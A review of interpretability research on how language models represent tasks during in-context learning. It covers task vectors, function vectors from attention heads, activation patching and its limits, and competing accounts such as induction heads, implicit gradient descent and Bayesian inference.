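# Task vectors and the internal representations behind in-context learning

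## In-context learning and the idea of a task vector

In-context learning is a language model's ability to perform a task that it infers from examples or experience in its prompt, while its weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same. *In-context Learning* (Atkinson and Harsha, 2024) dates the modern study of it to GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model that matched the best results of its time on many language benchmarks without further training. In an example from *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023), a model receives the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" and continues with "Yellow". The two completed pairs are demonstrations, and Corn is the query. In-context learning also includes adapting to actions and rewards recorded in the prompt.

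In ordinary machine learning, examples change a model's weights, which then encode the rule. Here the weights stay the same. The model processes Corn with the same weights it used for Apple, and it would use those weights even if the prompt had asked for plurals. "Yellow" appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model cannot simply repeat it. Presumably the model already knew from its training that corn is yellow, and the demonstrations showed only that the answer should be a colour. That information must be in the activations, the temporary numbers that the model computes while it processes the prompt. Researchers study task vectors to find out where in the activations the information is and what form it takes.

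### Inside a transformer

The models studied are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), give each token a vector, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this computation using a residual stream, a running sum of vectors at each token position. Each layer reads from the sum and adds its output to it. A token's hidden state at a given layer is the value of this sum after that layer. Many of these experiments use LLaMA 7B, a 2023 model from Meta whose hidden states each contain 4,096 numbers.

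Each layer contains several attention heads and a feed-forward network, usually called an MLP. A head assigns weights that sum to one to the current token and those before it, then outputs the weighted sum of vectors it computes from those tokens. The MLP then transforms each token's vector separately, so only the heads move information between positions. The model predicts the next token from the hidden state at the last token, here the arrow after Corn, so any information from the demonstrations that affects the answer must reach that arrow before the final layer.

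Researchers study these states with four operations. Patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with an activation from another run. Steering adds a vector to the activations, so a hidden state v becomes v + m·d, where d is a direction and m a strength. Ablation tests whether behaviour depends on a component by removing or neutralising it, for instance by replacing a head's output with its average over many prompts. A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read some quantity from the activations without changing the run. Atkinson and Harsha describe how Akyürek and colleagues trained small transformers on linear regression problems and could read the regression weights out of the later layers. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but showing that the model uses it requires an operation that changes the computation.

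### Splitting the model into learning and application

Hendel and colleagues borrowed their hypothesis from statistical learning theory. There, a learning algorithm takes a training set and picks a parameter vector θ, and a fixed function then applies θ to new inputs. A linear classifier, for example, computes θ·x. Let T be the transformer, S the demonstrations, x the query, and [S, x] the prompt that joins them. The hypothesis is

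T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))

The learning step A compresses the demonstrations S into a vector θ = A(S). The application step f then produces the answer from the query and θ alone. Hendel and colleagues proposed that the first L layers build θ at the final arrow in the prompt and the remaining layers apply it. In their first patching experiments, inserting a hidden state from a prompt with demonstrations into a prompt without any restored most of the accuracy lost by leaving them out.

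The equation alone would hold for any model, because A(S) could be a complete copy of S. It becomes a substantive claim only when θ must be a single hidden state, a few thousand numbers at one position in one layer, and must satisfy two kinds of independence that nothing in a transformer guarantees.

A must not depend on the query. But the final arrow comes after Corn, so heads in the first L layers can mix information about Corn into the arrow's hidden state while they collect the rule. The vector could then encode something like "the colour of corn", which would be useless for any other query. Similarly, f must depend on the demonstrations only through θ, but heads in the later layers can still attend to "Apple → Red" directly. A transformer could fail to meet these conditions by working like a nearest-neighbour method, which answers a query by finding the most similar demonstrations and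 reusing their labels. This requires comparing the query with each demonstration, so a summary made in advance would not help.

*Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) recounts that Ilharco and colleagues originally introduced the term "task vector" for the difference between the weights of a fine-tuned model (one trained further on a particular task) and those of the original model. That vector has one entry for each weight, about seven billion in a model the size of LLaMA 7B, and adding it changes the model's weights. Hendel and colleagues knowingly reused the name for an activation vector, which leaves the weights unchanged. In work on in-context learning, the term alone now usually means the activation vector.

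### Four claims that need separate evidence

The claim that in-context learning "creates a task vector" may mean several things. The weakest version is that a vector computed from demonstrations is sufficient to make the model perform the task in a zero-shot prompt, which contains the query but no demonstrations. Patching tests this directly, but a positive result shows only that the later layers can turn such a vector into the right behaviour.

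A model relies on a task vector if it uses the vector in normal operation, when the demonstrations are in the prompt. Under those conditions, the model may have other ways to reach the answer and make little use of the vector. To test reliance, researchers have to damage the vector while keeping the full prompt, or show demonstrations of one task and insert the vector of another. The second test is not conclusive, because the inserted vector might override a process the model would otherwise have used.

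If a task vector is independent of the query and the examples, a vector extracted with Plum as the query should also work for Corn, and a vector from the examples Apple and Lime should have the same effect as one from two other fruits. Many researchers average activations over a large number of prompts before they insert the result, which removes whatever was particular to each prompt. Success with an averaged vector shows that the shared part is enough to trigger the task, but the vector in any single prompt may still depend heavily on its query and examples.

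Finally there is the claim that one vector is enough for most tasks. Hendel and colleagues did not go so far: they used simple tasks with one-token answers and warned that complex ones might need a more elaborate parameterisation. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, give a reason to expect trouble. For any attention head, they show that

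u = w·u′ + b

where u is the head's output with demonstrations in the prompt, u′ is its output when it ignores them, w is the share of attention left on the other tokens, and b is what the head retrieves from the demonstrations. So demonstrations do two things to a head: they add something, and they shrink what was there already. A fixed added vector imitates the addition and leaves out the shrinking. In four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, Xiong and colleagues found that fixed vectors recover much of the benefit of demonstrations on tasks such as converting a word to upper case, and fall short where the answer depends on detailed work with the input.

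### Other accounts of in-context learning

Explanations of in-context learning existed before task vectors. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) lists copying, an update during the forward pass (a single run of the model over its input), and inference over a latent task. Whether an explanation conflicts with the task vector account depends on the explanation and, for copying, on the version.

The copying account explains in-context learning through induction heads. After a sequence [A][B] … [A], an induction head raises the probability of [B]. A head in an earlier layer marks each token with the token before it, and the induction head finds the token marked "A", which is B, and copies it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that such heads, including fuzzy versions that match similar tokens, produce most in-context learning. Their evidence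 was causal for small models without MLPs and mostly correlational for large ones. They measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, rather than its accuracy on demonstrated tasks. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, took both measurements in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Ablating the heads that build function vectors (task vectors summed from the outputs of a few heads) greatly reduced few-shot accuracy. In models above a billion parameters, ablating induction heads while sparing the function-vector heads reduced it about as little as ablating random heads.

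Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, addressed the same question by training a one-billion-parameter model without scoring it on tokens that an induction head could have predicted, which made up 31.7% of the data. The model became far worse at repeating random sequences. On 34 tasks that require a new answer rather than a copied one, it averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for a normally trained model. When no demonstration contained the correct answer, it scored 22.1%, against the normal model's 15.1%. The scores are low and the models small, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that literal copying drives such tasks, and literal copying now seems an unlikely explanation of the Corn prompt. A more abstract kind of induction may well produce the vector. Yin and Steinhardt saw many function-vector heads begin training as induction heads, and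 *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads that perform induction over abstract variables and whose outputs can look like function vectors.

On the second account, the forward pass imitates gradient descent, the standard training method, which shifts weights in whatever direction reduces the error on the examples. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, considered a linear model y = Wx and N demonstrations (xᵢ, yᵢ). One step with learning rate η on the squared error changes W by

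ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ

and the prediction for a query x therefore changes by −(η/N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢᵀx). This is a sum over demonstrations, each weighted by its similarity to the query, and an attention layer without the usual normalisation of its weights can compute exactly such a sum. Small transformers that they trained on regression problems arrived at weights matching the construction. Language models are another matter. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, pointed out that gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order, while the outputs of LLaMA 7B shift when the demonstrations change places. They left the equivalence as an open hypothesis.

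Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved a more general result, that a context has the same effect on a transformer block as a rank-one change (a matrix built from just two vectors) to the first weights of its MLP. The model never computes this change. The equivalence holds for any prompt, even with untrained weights, so it is not evidence that the model has learned a task. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the proof to more realistic blocks but checked it only on linear regression.

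Gradient descent is compatible with the task vector account, because it could be what A computes. ΔW depends only on the demonstrations, as θ should, although the layer in von Oswald's construction does not store it at any single token. The nearest-neighbour method is the competing explanation. In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) compared three language models with simple classifiers on six text classification datasets. They found that the models' outputs were slightly closer to those of nearest neighbours than to those of logistic regression, which learns by gradient descent. However, they chose demonstrations that were similar to the query, and matching outputs are weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

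The Bayesian account starts from training data. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, suppose that each training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", that a model must infer in order to predict the text. A prompt like "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" sets off the same inference:

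p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

As demonstrations accumulate, the second factor concentrates on one concept, and the prediction follows it. Xie and colleagues proved this for artificial documents, provided the concept appeared in training and is distinct enough from the others. For real models the evidence is mixed. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) fitted a Bayesian formula to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to questions about personality. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with held-out answers. But *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate the martingale property, which requires that a learner's predictions not drift on average as it conditions on data it expects to see.

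This account describes the strategy a model follows, whereas the task vector concerns how the model's components carry it out. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) separate these two questions in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, and they predicted the outputs of small transformers almost perfectly without looking at the weights. A hidden state could encode p(concept | prompt), and *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports a small transformer in which a patched vector does this. If large models work this way, their vectors should change as demonstrations accumulate and the inference becomes more certain, which is hard to reconcile with strict independence from the examples. In Bigelow and colleagues' model, demonstrations supply evidence for a concept while steering raises its prior probability, so a vector and a set of demonstrations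 could produce the same behaviour by different means.

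## Moving a hidden state from one prompt to another

In an ordinary run, the vector may depend on the query and the later layers can still attend to the demonstrations, so we cannot test whether the model separates learning from application. Hendel and colleagues prevented both problems by using two separate runs of the same model.

### The procedure

The first run takes the demonstrations followed by a dummy query, for example "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →". The hidden state of the last arrow after layer L is the task vector θ. The second run takes only the real query, "Corn →". Corn was not in the first prompt, so θ cannot contain anything about it. At layer L, the experimenter overwrites the arrow's hidden state with θ and runs the remaining layers. Attention heads at the arrow can still attend to Corn, but θ is their only source of information about the demonstrations.

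Hendel and colleagues also tried a more direct way to make θ independent of the query, by blocking attention to the query, but this worked poorly. The result counts slightly against the hypothesis, since blocking attention should not affect a vector that does not depend on the query. However, it also puts the model in a condition that did not occur in training, which may explain the poor result.

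An online post, *Task vectors & analogy making in LLMs*, runs through one case in Llama 2, the successor to LLaMA. Given only "France →", the model continues with "Italy", as if the prompt had begun a list of countries. The source prompt is "Egypt → Cairo, Norway → Oslo, Estonia →", which the model correctly completes with "Tallinn". The post's author saved the last token's hidden state at layer 14 of this run and wrote it over the last token's state at layer 14 of the "France →" run. The output changed from "Italy" to "Paris". Neither France nor Paris appears in the source prompt, so the model must have arrived at Paris after the patch, by combining the saved state with what it had computed about France. (Here the real query Estonia played the part of the dummy.)

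### Results on 18 tasks

Hendel and colleagues used 18 tasks in four categories: algorithmic (such as giving the next letter of the alphabet or the last item of a list), translation, linguistic (plurals, tenses, antonyms) and factual knowledge (capitals, continents, religions, languages). Every answer was a single token. The models were LLaMA with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, GPT-J with 6 billion, and Pythia with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion. Averaged over tasks, patching kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy the models reached with the full prompt. They reached only 10 to 20% with the query alone.

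The averages conceal a good deal of variation:

| Model and task | Query alone | Query with patched vector | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B, mean of 18 tasks | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| LLaMA 13B, present to past tense | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| LLaMA 13B, country to capital | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| LLaMA 13B, French to English | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| LLaMA 13B, previous letter | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
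| LLaMA 30B, first item of a list | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Pythia 12B, next letter | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Pythia 2.8B, Spanish to English | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Pythia 2.8B, English to Spanish | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.76 |

The past-tense result is very clear, but the list result is uninformative because LLaMA 30B picks the first item even without demonstrations or a vector. Pythia 2.8B can translate into Spanish with the full prompt, but the vector recovers only a third of that accuracy. The vector for the opposite direction works almost perfectly. LLaMA 7B translates into Spanish about as well with the vector (0.78) as with the prompt (0.76), so the task alone does not explain Pythia's failure. In the next-letter task, the vector did better than the prompt it came from, perhaps because the letters in the demonstrations are plausible wrong answers.

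The main result holds in newer models. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), Li, Campbell and colleagues repeated the procedure on Google's Gemma 3 models of 4 to 27 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen3 models of 4 to 14 billion. In Gemma, the vectors transferred well on 12 of 14 simple tasks and failed mainly on two that involve counting.

### Why the middle layers work best

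Hendel and colleagues chose L by trying different layers on a development set, a group of queries kept separate from the test queries. Accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in every model, even though LLaMA 7B has 32 layers and LLaMA 30B has 60.

The two-step hypothesis predicts a peak in the middle layers. If L is too small, the heads have not yet gathered the rule from the demonstrations. If it is too large, the arrow's state has already become a prediction for the dummy query, and few layers remain to process Corn. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) observed this progression in Idefics2, a model that accepts both images and text. At each layer, they converted the final token's hidden state into the words it most resembled. For a country-to-capital prompt, the early layers gave a token that stands for the colon at the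 end of the prompt, the middle layers gave "headquarters", and the late layers gave names of cities such as Rome. Whether the examples in this prompt were text or images, the state represented the input for about the first 50% of layers, the task for the next 40% and the answer for the last 10%. Patching worked best with states from the task phase.

In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) found a similar pattern without patching. They measured how much of a hidden state lies in the space spanned by the average states of different tasks. This share was highest at mid-depth in 11 of 12 models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The exception was Gemma-3-4B, although Li and colleagues found that its middle layers were generally the best to patch.

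The best L marks a point by which the task information is ready and still usable, but it does not show where the model works out the task. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that a state patched at one layer carries the results of all earlier layers. To find the components that supplied the information, researchers need to patch smaller parts of the model, as in the work on function vectors.

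### A vector that contradicts the prompt

In the main experiment the second run contains no demonstrations, so the later layers could not have used them even if they normally do. Hendel and colleagues therefore ran a conflict test. They gave a model demonstrations of one task and patched in the vector of another task that takes the same kind of input:

| Task in the prompt | Accuracy on it, no patch | Task of the patched vector | Accuracy on the vector's task |
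|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | 0.92 | To uppercase | 0.77 |
| Last item of a list | 0.95 | First item of a list | 0.78 |
| Present to past tense | 0.96 | Present to gerund | 0.95 |

For the letter d, the correct answer is e under the prompt's task and D under the vector's task. No answer can match both, so accuracy on the next-letter task must have fallen from 0.92 to at most 0.23, even though the demonstrations were still available to the later layers.

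Hendel and colleagues conclude that the model mainly relies on θ and largely disregards the demonstrations. The test shows that the later layers follow the vector when the two conflict, but it is weaker evidence about how the model works without intervention. Overwriting the arrow's state removes everything the first L layers put there, whether that was a compact rule or a partial comparison of the query with each demonstration. A model that used a nearest-neighbour method would therefore also lose its partial result and receive a complete instruction for another task. A more informative experiment would patch in a state with no task information, such as the arrow's state from a run on the query alone, and leave the demonstrations in the prompt. If the model still answered correctly, its later layers would be able to do the task from the demonstrations without the vector.

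Three pairs of tasks is also a small sample, and the effect is less reliable elsewhere. Luo and colleagues ran a similar test on Idefics2, using vectors taken from written instructions. When the prompt asked one question about an image and the vector carried another, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged that Idefics2 attempted the vector's question 36% of the time. For creative requests, such as inventing a book title when the prompt asked for a company name, it did so 65% of the time. The vectors still worked much more often than writing the overriding instruction into the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a user's request), which succeeded 9% and 6% of the time, respectively.

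In the same experiments, one model formed a useful vector but made little use of it. Luo and colleagues gave Idefics2 five worked examples in text, followed by an image as the query. Its accuracy averaged 0.18 over six tasks, barely better than the 0.14 obtained by always giving the most common answer in the examples. When they instead patched the vector from those examples into a run on the image alone, accuracy rose to 0.51. The vector must also have formed in the ordinary prompt, because a transformer processes the examples before it reaches the image. Yet with that prompt, the model often repeated its input instead of doing the task. Someone who saw only the patching result would greatly overestimate what the model does unaided in this setting.

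### How stable and how readable the vectors are

If θ represents the task, it should stay roughly the same when the demonstrations and the dummy query change. Hendel and colleagues generated 50 vectors for each task in LLaMA 7B, using different demonstrations and a different dummy query each time. They mapped the vectors to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. The vectors formed a separate cluster for each task, and tasks of the same category lay near one another. t-SNE can distort distances, so a direct comparison of the vectors is better evidence. It showed that vectors of the same task were closer to each other than to vectors of other tasks.

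This supports stability only in a relative sense. The vectors within a cluster still differ, and the comparison doesn't show whether those differences affect the answers. The demonstrations clearly mattered in Li and colleagues' experiments, where vectors from prompts with more examples restored more accuracy, roughly in step with the accuracy of the full prompts. In the Gemma models, the vectors also tended to vary less as examples were added, as one would expect if the examples reduced the model's uncertainty about the task. In some Qwen3 models, they tended to vary more.

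Another weakness of clustering as evidence is that it can't distinguish a state that can trigger the task from one that only identifies it. Li and colleagues used prompts that marked each input with "Q:" and each output with "A:". They trained linear probes to identify the task from the hidden states of these markers, and the probes were almost perfectly accurate at every marker. Differences in vocabulary could explain part of this, since a prompt about countries contains different words from one about fruit, but accuracy stayed high among tasks that shared their vocabulary. Yet when they patched the states into the matching positions of a zero-shot prompt, only the state at the colon just before the answer restored performance on most tasks. The others had almost no effect.

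Hendel and colleagues also passed each task vector θ through the matrix that a model normally uses to turn its last hidden state into a prediction, and listed the tokens with the highest scores. For French to English in LLaMA 13B, the top 20 included "English" and "translate". For the previous-letter task, they included "alphabet" and "preceding". None of these words was in the prompt, so the vector seems to hold some description of the task. But the same lists contain "Mason", "Santi" and "Stuart", and in Pythia 12B they consist mostly of single letters and words like "the" and "and". GPT-J's list for capitals has London, Paris and Berlin near the top, which looks more like a set of possible answers than a description of the task.

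A word read from a vector may also play no part in the computation. In the Llama 2 post, "reverse" was among the top tokens when the model was reversing sequences of numbers, but subtracting that word's embedding, the vector that represents it, left the output unchanged. Later studies have used better tools to decode the vectors.

### What patching can and cannot establish

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of patching. Moving an activation from a prompt where the model succeeds into one where it fails tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Moving an activation the other way tests whether the one it replaces was necessary. Neither result implies the other. For example, if two components can each produce the answer alone, restoring either one is enough, but removing only one changes nothing. Real models contain such backups, including attention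 heads that take over when a researcher disables the usual one. Hendel and colleagues' main experiment moves states only in the first direction, so the 80 to 90% figure measures sufficiency.

A successful patch also captures every relevant difference between the two prompts, not only the rule. The demonstrations missing from "Corn →" also show that the arrow separates an input from an output, that the answer should be one word, and what kind of word it should be. Part of what θ restores may therefore be this general information rather than the rule. The conflict test controls for this better because both tasks use arrows and the same inputs, and in the uppercase and next-letter pair, all the outputs are single letters.

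Accuracy is also a coarse measure because it changes only when the right answer becomes the model's first choice. A patched model that gives "Yellow" slightly more probability than any other answer scores the same as one that gives it nearly all the probability. Heimersheim and Nanda consider accuracy acceptable for confirming a hypothesis, but recommend continuous measures when searching for the components involved. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the choice of measure and the way of disrupting the prompt can change the conclusion.

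A more fundamental worry is that patching may create conditions that never occur in normal use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several common interventions push hidden states outside the range a model naturally produces. This is often harmless because later layers ignore the difference. But in what they call pernicious cases, the model produces the expected answer through a pathway it does not normally use. In a small artificial circuit they built to illustrate this, adding the average difference between two classes moved an example of class B into class A, but only by activating a unit that stays inactive for every genuine member of A.

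Hendel and colleagues' method is less exposed to this than many others because it inserts a complete state that the model produced, without averaging or rescaling. The combination is still unnatural, since the arrow's state reflects several demonstrations and the new prompt has none. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether patches of this kind depend on abnormal activity in later layers. They reran successful patches while keeping each later neuron they monitored within its range in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. In four models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters, the loss exceeded the typical preference in a normal run for 0.0% of successful full-state patches.

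That is only partly reassuring, because the check caught 80 to 94% of the abnormal pathways that Liu and Chen had planted where individual neurons left their usual range, but at most 2.6% of those that used unusual combinations of normal values. The tasks were choosing between "is" and "are", between "he" and "she", and between two names. These tests used nearly identical source and target prompts, whereas Hendel and colleagues moved a state into a prompt with no demonstrations.

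Yan and colleagues call procedures for finding task vectors, such as the dummy query, largely ad hoc, because researchers try a few layers or components and accept whichever one produces the right behaviour. Hendel and colleagues choose L on a development set, which avoids tuning it to the test queries. But a search over layers can show only that some layer has a state that works, not that the model's computation divides there.

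The tasks also favour the method. The model has already learned how France and Paris are related during training, so one vector may be enough to select that capability. A one-token answer also helps, because the model produces it at the patched position. Any further tokens come from new positions, which can use the vector only by attending back to it. This can work, as in the Llama 2 post, where a patched vector made the model continue "4 5 6 to 6" with "5 4" instead of "7 8". But when Li and colleagues asked for several outputs that each followed a different rule, the vector usually supported only the first.

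Hendel and colleagues did not establish whether the same mechanism operates in tasks such as arithmetic reasoning. They also did not explain how a model uses its weights to form the vector, or how the later layers turn it into an answer.

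## Tracing the task to particular attention heads

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) patched single attention heads instead of whole hidden states to find which components supply the task information. According to their project page, their preprint appeared on the same day as that of Hendel and colleagues. A conference published the paper in 2024.

They began with a similar experiment. They averaged the last token's hidden state over many prompts for one task, then added the average to the hidden state of a zero-shot prompt instead of overwriting it. In GPT-J, adding the antonym average at layer 12 produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. An average state still contains much that is unrelated to the task, so they tried to isolate the useful part. They searched the attention heads because only attention heads move information between tokens.

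### Building a function vector

The method starts from good prompts, those that the model answers correctly. For each head j and task t, average the head's output at the last token over the set P_t of good prompts:

ā(j,t) = (1/|P_t|) Σ a_j(p), summed over the prompts p in P_t

Todd and colleagues used 100 prompts per task, each with ten demonstrations. Averaging over these prompts keeps what they have in common and removes most of what is specific to any one prompt.

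Next, corrupt some prompts by shuffling the outputs among the demonstrations, so that a prompt might pair France with Cairo and Egypt with Oslo. Run the model on a corrupted prompt p̃, replace the output of one head with its average from the good prompts, and measure the change in the probability of the correct answer y:

CIE(j, p̃) = f(p̃ | a_j := ā(j,t))[y] − f(p̃)[y]

Here f(p̃)[y] is the probability that the model gives to y. CIE stands for causal indirect effect. Its average over corrupted prompts and tasks is the head's average indirect effect, or AIE. The function vector for task t is then the sum of the average outputs of the set A of heads with the highest AIE:

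v_t = Σ ā(j,t), summed over the heads j in A

The method uses the same heads for every task, and only their average outputs differ. The experimenter applies the vector v_t by adding it to the last token's hidden state about a third of the way through the model (layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J).

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a model has three heads whose outputs each contain three numbers, and we want a function vector for capitals. On two corrupted prompts, the model gives the right capital probabilities of 0.10 and 0.20. With head A's average inserted, these become 0.18 and 0.24, so the gains are 0.08 and 0.04, or 0.06 on average. Repeating this for the other heads, and for a second task, might give:

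| Head (all numbers invented) | Gain, capitals | Gain, plurals | AIE | Average output, capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 | (2, 0, 1) |
| B | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | (0, 1, −1) |
| C | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.005 | (5, 5, 5) |

If we keep two heads, the function vector for capitals is (2, 0, 1) + (0, 1, −1) = (2, 1, 0). Head C has the largest output, but the method leaves it out because inserting that output does not help.

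Shuffling the outputs is a better baseline than removing the demonstrations. A shuffled prompt still shows the format and the kind of answer required, so a head that supplies only this information has little effect. However, this control applies only to choosing the heads. The vector is the sum of those heads' full average outputs, so it may still contain information about the format, which would help in a zero-shot prompt.

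GPT-J has 448 heads, and Todd and colleagues used ten of them, because accuracy on most tasks levelled off at about that number. For Llama 2, they used 20 of 1,024 heads in the 7-billion-parameter model and 100 of 5,120 in the 70-billion-parameter model. The chosen heads were mostly in the middle layers, and in GPT-J they attended mainly to the outputs in the demonstrations. Their individual effects were small. The best head in GPT-J raised the probability of the right answer by about five percentage points. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a variant that scores heads on zero-shot prompts. In that paper, the high-scoring heads in GPT-J and Qwen3-4B ran from the middle to the late layers.

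A weakness of the AIE is that it tests heads one at a time. Olsson and colleagues had already warned that in-context learning depends in a complicated way on which heads remain, and is not a sum of separate contributions. If an MLP needs input from two heads, restoring either one alone may do nothing, and both would get low scores.

### What function vectors can do

For the main test, Todd and colleagues averaged accuracy over six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capitals, English to French, past tenses and plurals.

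| Model and vector | Query alone | Query alone, with vector | Shuffled prompt | Shuffled prompt, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B), average hidden state | 5.5% | 9.5% | 39.1% | 79.5% |
| GPT-J (6B), function vector | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B), function vector | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B), function vector | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

A vector built from ten heads therefore works much better than the whole averaged state they contribute to. The percentages count only queries that the model answered correctly with ten demonstrations, so the 57.5% for GPT-J means that the vector recovered a little over half of what the model could do with a full prompt. When Todd and colleagues dropped this filter for GPT-J, accuracy fell only slightly on a few tasks. They also scored only the first token of longer answers.

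On 34 further tasks, the zero-shot scores were lower, at 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B. In GPT-J the vector had little effect on four tasks, including synonyms and judging the sentiment of film reviews. The much higher scores on shuffled prompts suggest that the format and the list of possible answers help the model, while the vector supplies the rule. But the models got a third to a half of the shuffled prompts right without any vector, so shuffling does not remove all the information about the task.

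The vectors came from prompts that marked inputs with "Q:" and outputs with "A:", so they might have worked only in that format. Todd and colleagues therefore tested them in GPT-J on 20 other templates. Adding the vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%, with wide variation. They also inserted query words into ordinary sentences, added the vector at the end of the prompt and at every token the model then generated, and looked for the right answer among the first few generated tokens. For sentences beginning 'The word "x", means', the antonym vector raised the share of completions containing the antonym from 1.5% to 55.2%. GPT-J normally explains "limitless" as "without limits", but with the vector it wrote "finite". Success depends a good deal on the sentence. The past-tense vector succeeded 49.3% of the time with this opening and 16.1% with "When I think of x, I usually". The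 French vector sometimes made GPT-J continue in French after it had translated the word, so the vector's effect evidently extends beyond translating one word.

Todd and colleagues conclude that the function vector triggers a computation in later layers and does not perform the task itself. Two findings count against the simpler explanation that the vector is a fixed step from one word to another, like the step from "king" to "queen" in older word embeddings. First, a single function vector produces antonyms in both directions, which a fixed step cannot do. If adding v to "big" gave "small", and adding v to "small" gave "big", then 2v would have to be zero, and adding v would change nothing. Second, adding the vector in the late layers has almost no effect, although a direct step towards the answer should work there too.

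### Adding vectors to compose tasks

If function vectors represent tasks in a regular way, arithmetic on them might produce vectors for new tasks. Todd and colleagues used lists of words as inputs and tried combinations such as

v(capital of last) = v(capital of first) + v(copy last) − v(copy first)

For the input "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", the combined vector should produce "Paris". This test counted all queries, including those the model got wrong when given demonstrations.

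| Model and task | Ten demonstrations | Vector extracted for the task | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, capital of last country | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| GPT-J, past tense of last verb | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| GPT-J, French for last word | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Llama 2 13B, capital of last country | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Llama 2 70B, capital of last country | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 2 70B, French for last word | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

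In GPT-J, the combined vector for capitals did better than ten demonstrations, but the one for French hardly worked. The pattern was different in Llama 2 13B. The results were far more regular in the 70B model, where the combined vector did as well as the directly extracted vector or better on all eight tasks, with a gap of at most 0.08. Its failure on French therefore comes from function vectors working poorly on that task, not from the arithmetic. All eight tasks separate neatly into choosing a word and transforming it, so the results are weak evidence about composition in general.

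### Whether models need these heads

All of these experiments test sufficiency. Yin and Steinhardt ablated heads in their 12 models to test whether the models rely on them, and the design of this test explains why they disagreed with previous work on induction heads.

Each head received two scores. The function-vector score is based on the AIE. The induction score uses a random sequence repeated twice, and measures how much attention the head pays from a token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. The top 2% of heads on each score had no heads in common in seven models, and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five. Yet in most models, heads in one group scored at around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other measure. Ablating the top induction heads therefore also removes some of the function-vector mechanism.

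Yin and Steinhardt ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads by replacing their outputs with averages over all the tasks. They used 26 tasks to score the heads and 19 others to test the models. Ablating induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy by more than ablating random heads, but sparing the top function-vector heads removed most of the extra loss in the larger models. When they ablated function-vector heads and spared the top induction heads, accuracy still fell sharply. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

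Much of the earlier disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads on the older measure, which compares predictions early and late in a text, at least in models above 345 million parameters. But that measure can give odd results. Olsson and colleagues found that in small models, ablating most other heads seemed to improve the score, because a model that is worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from context.

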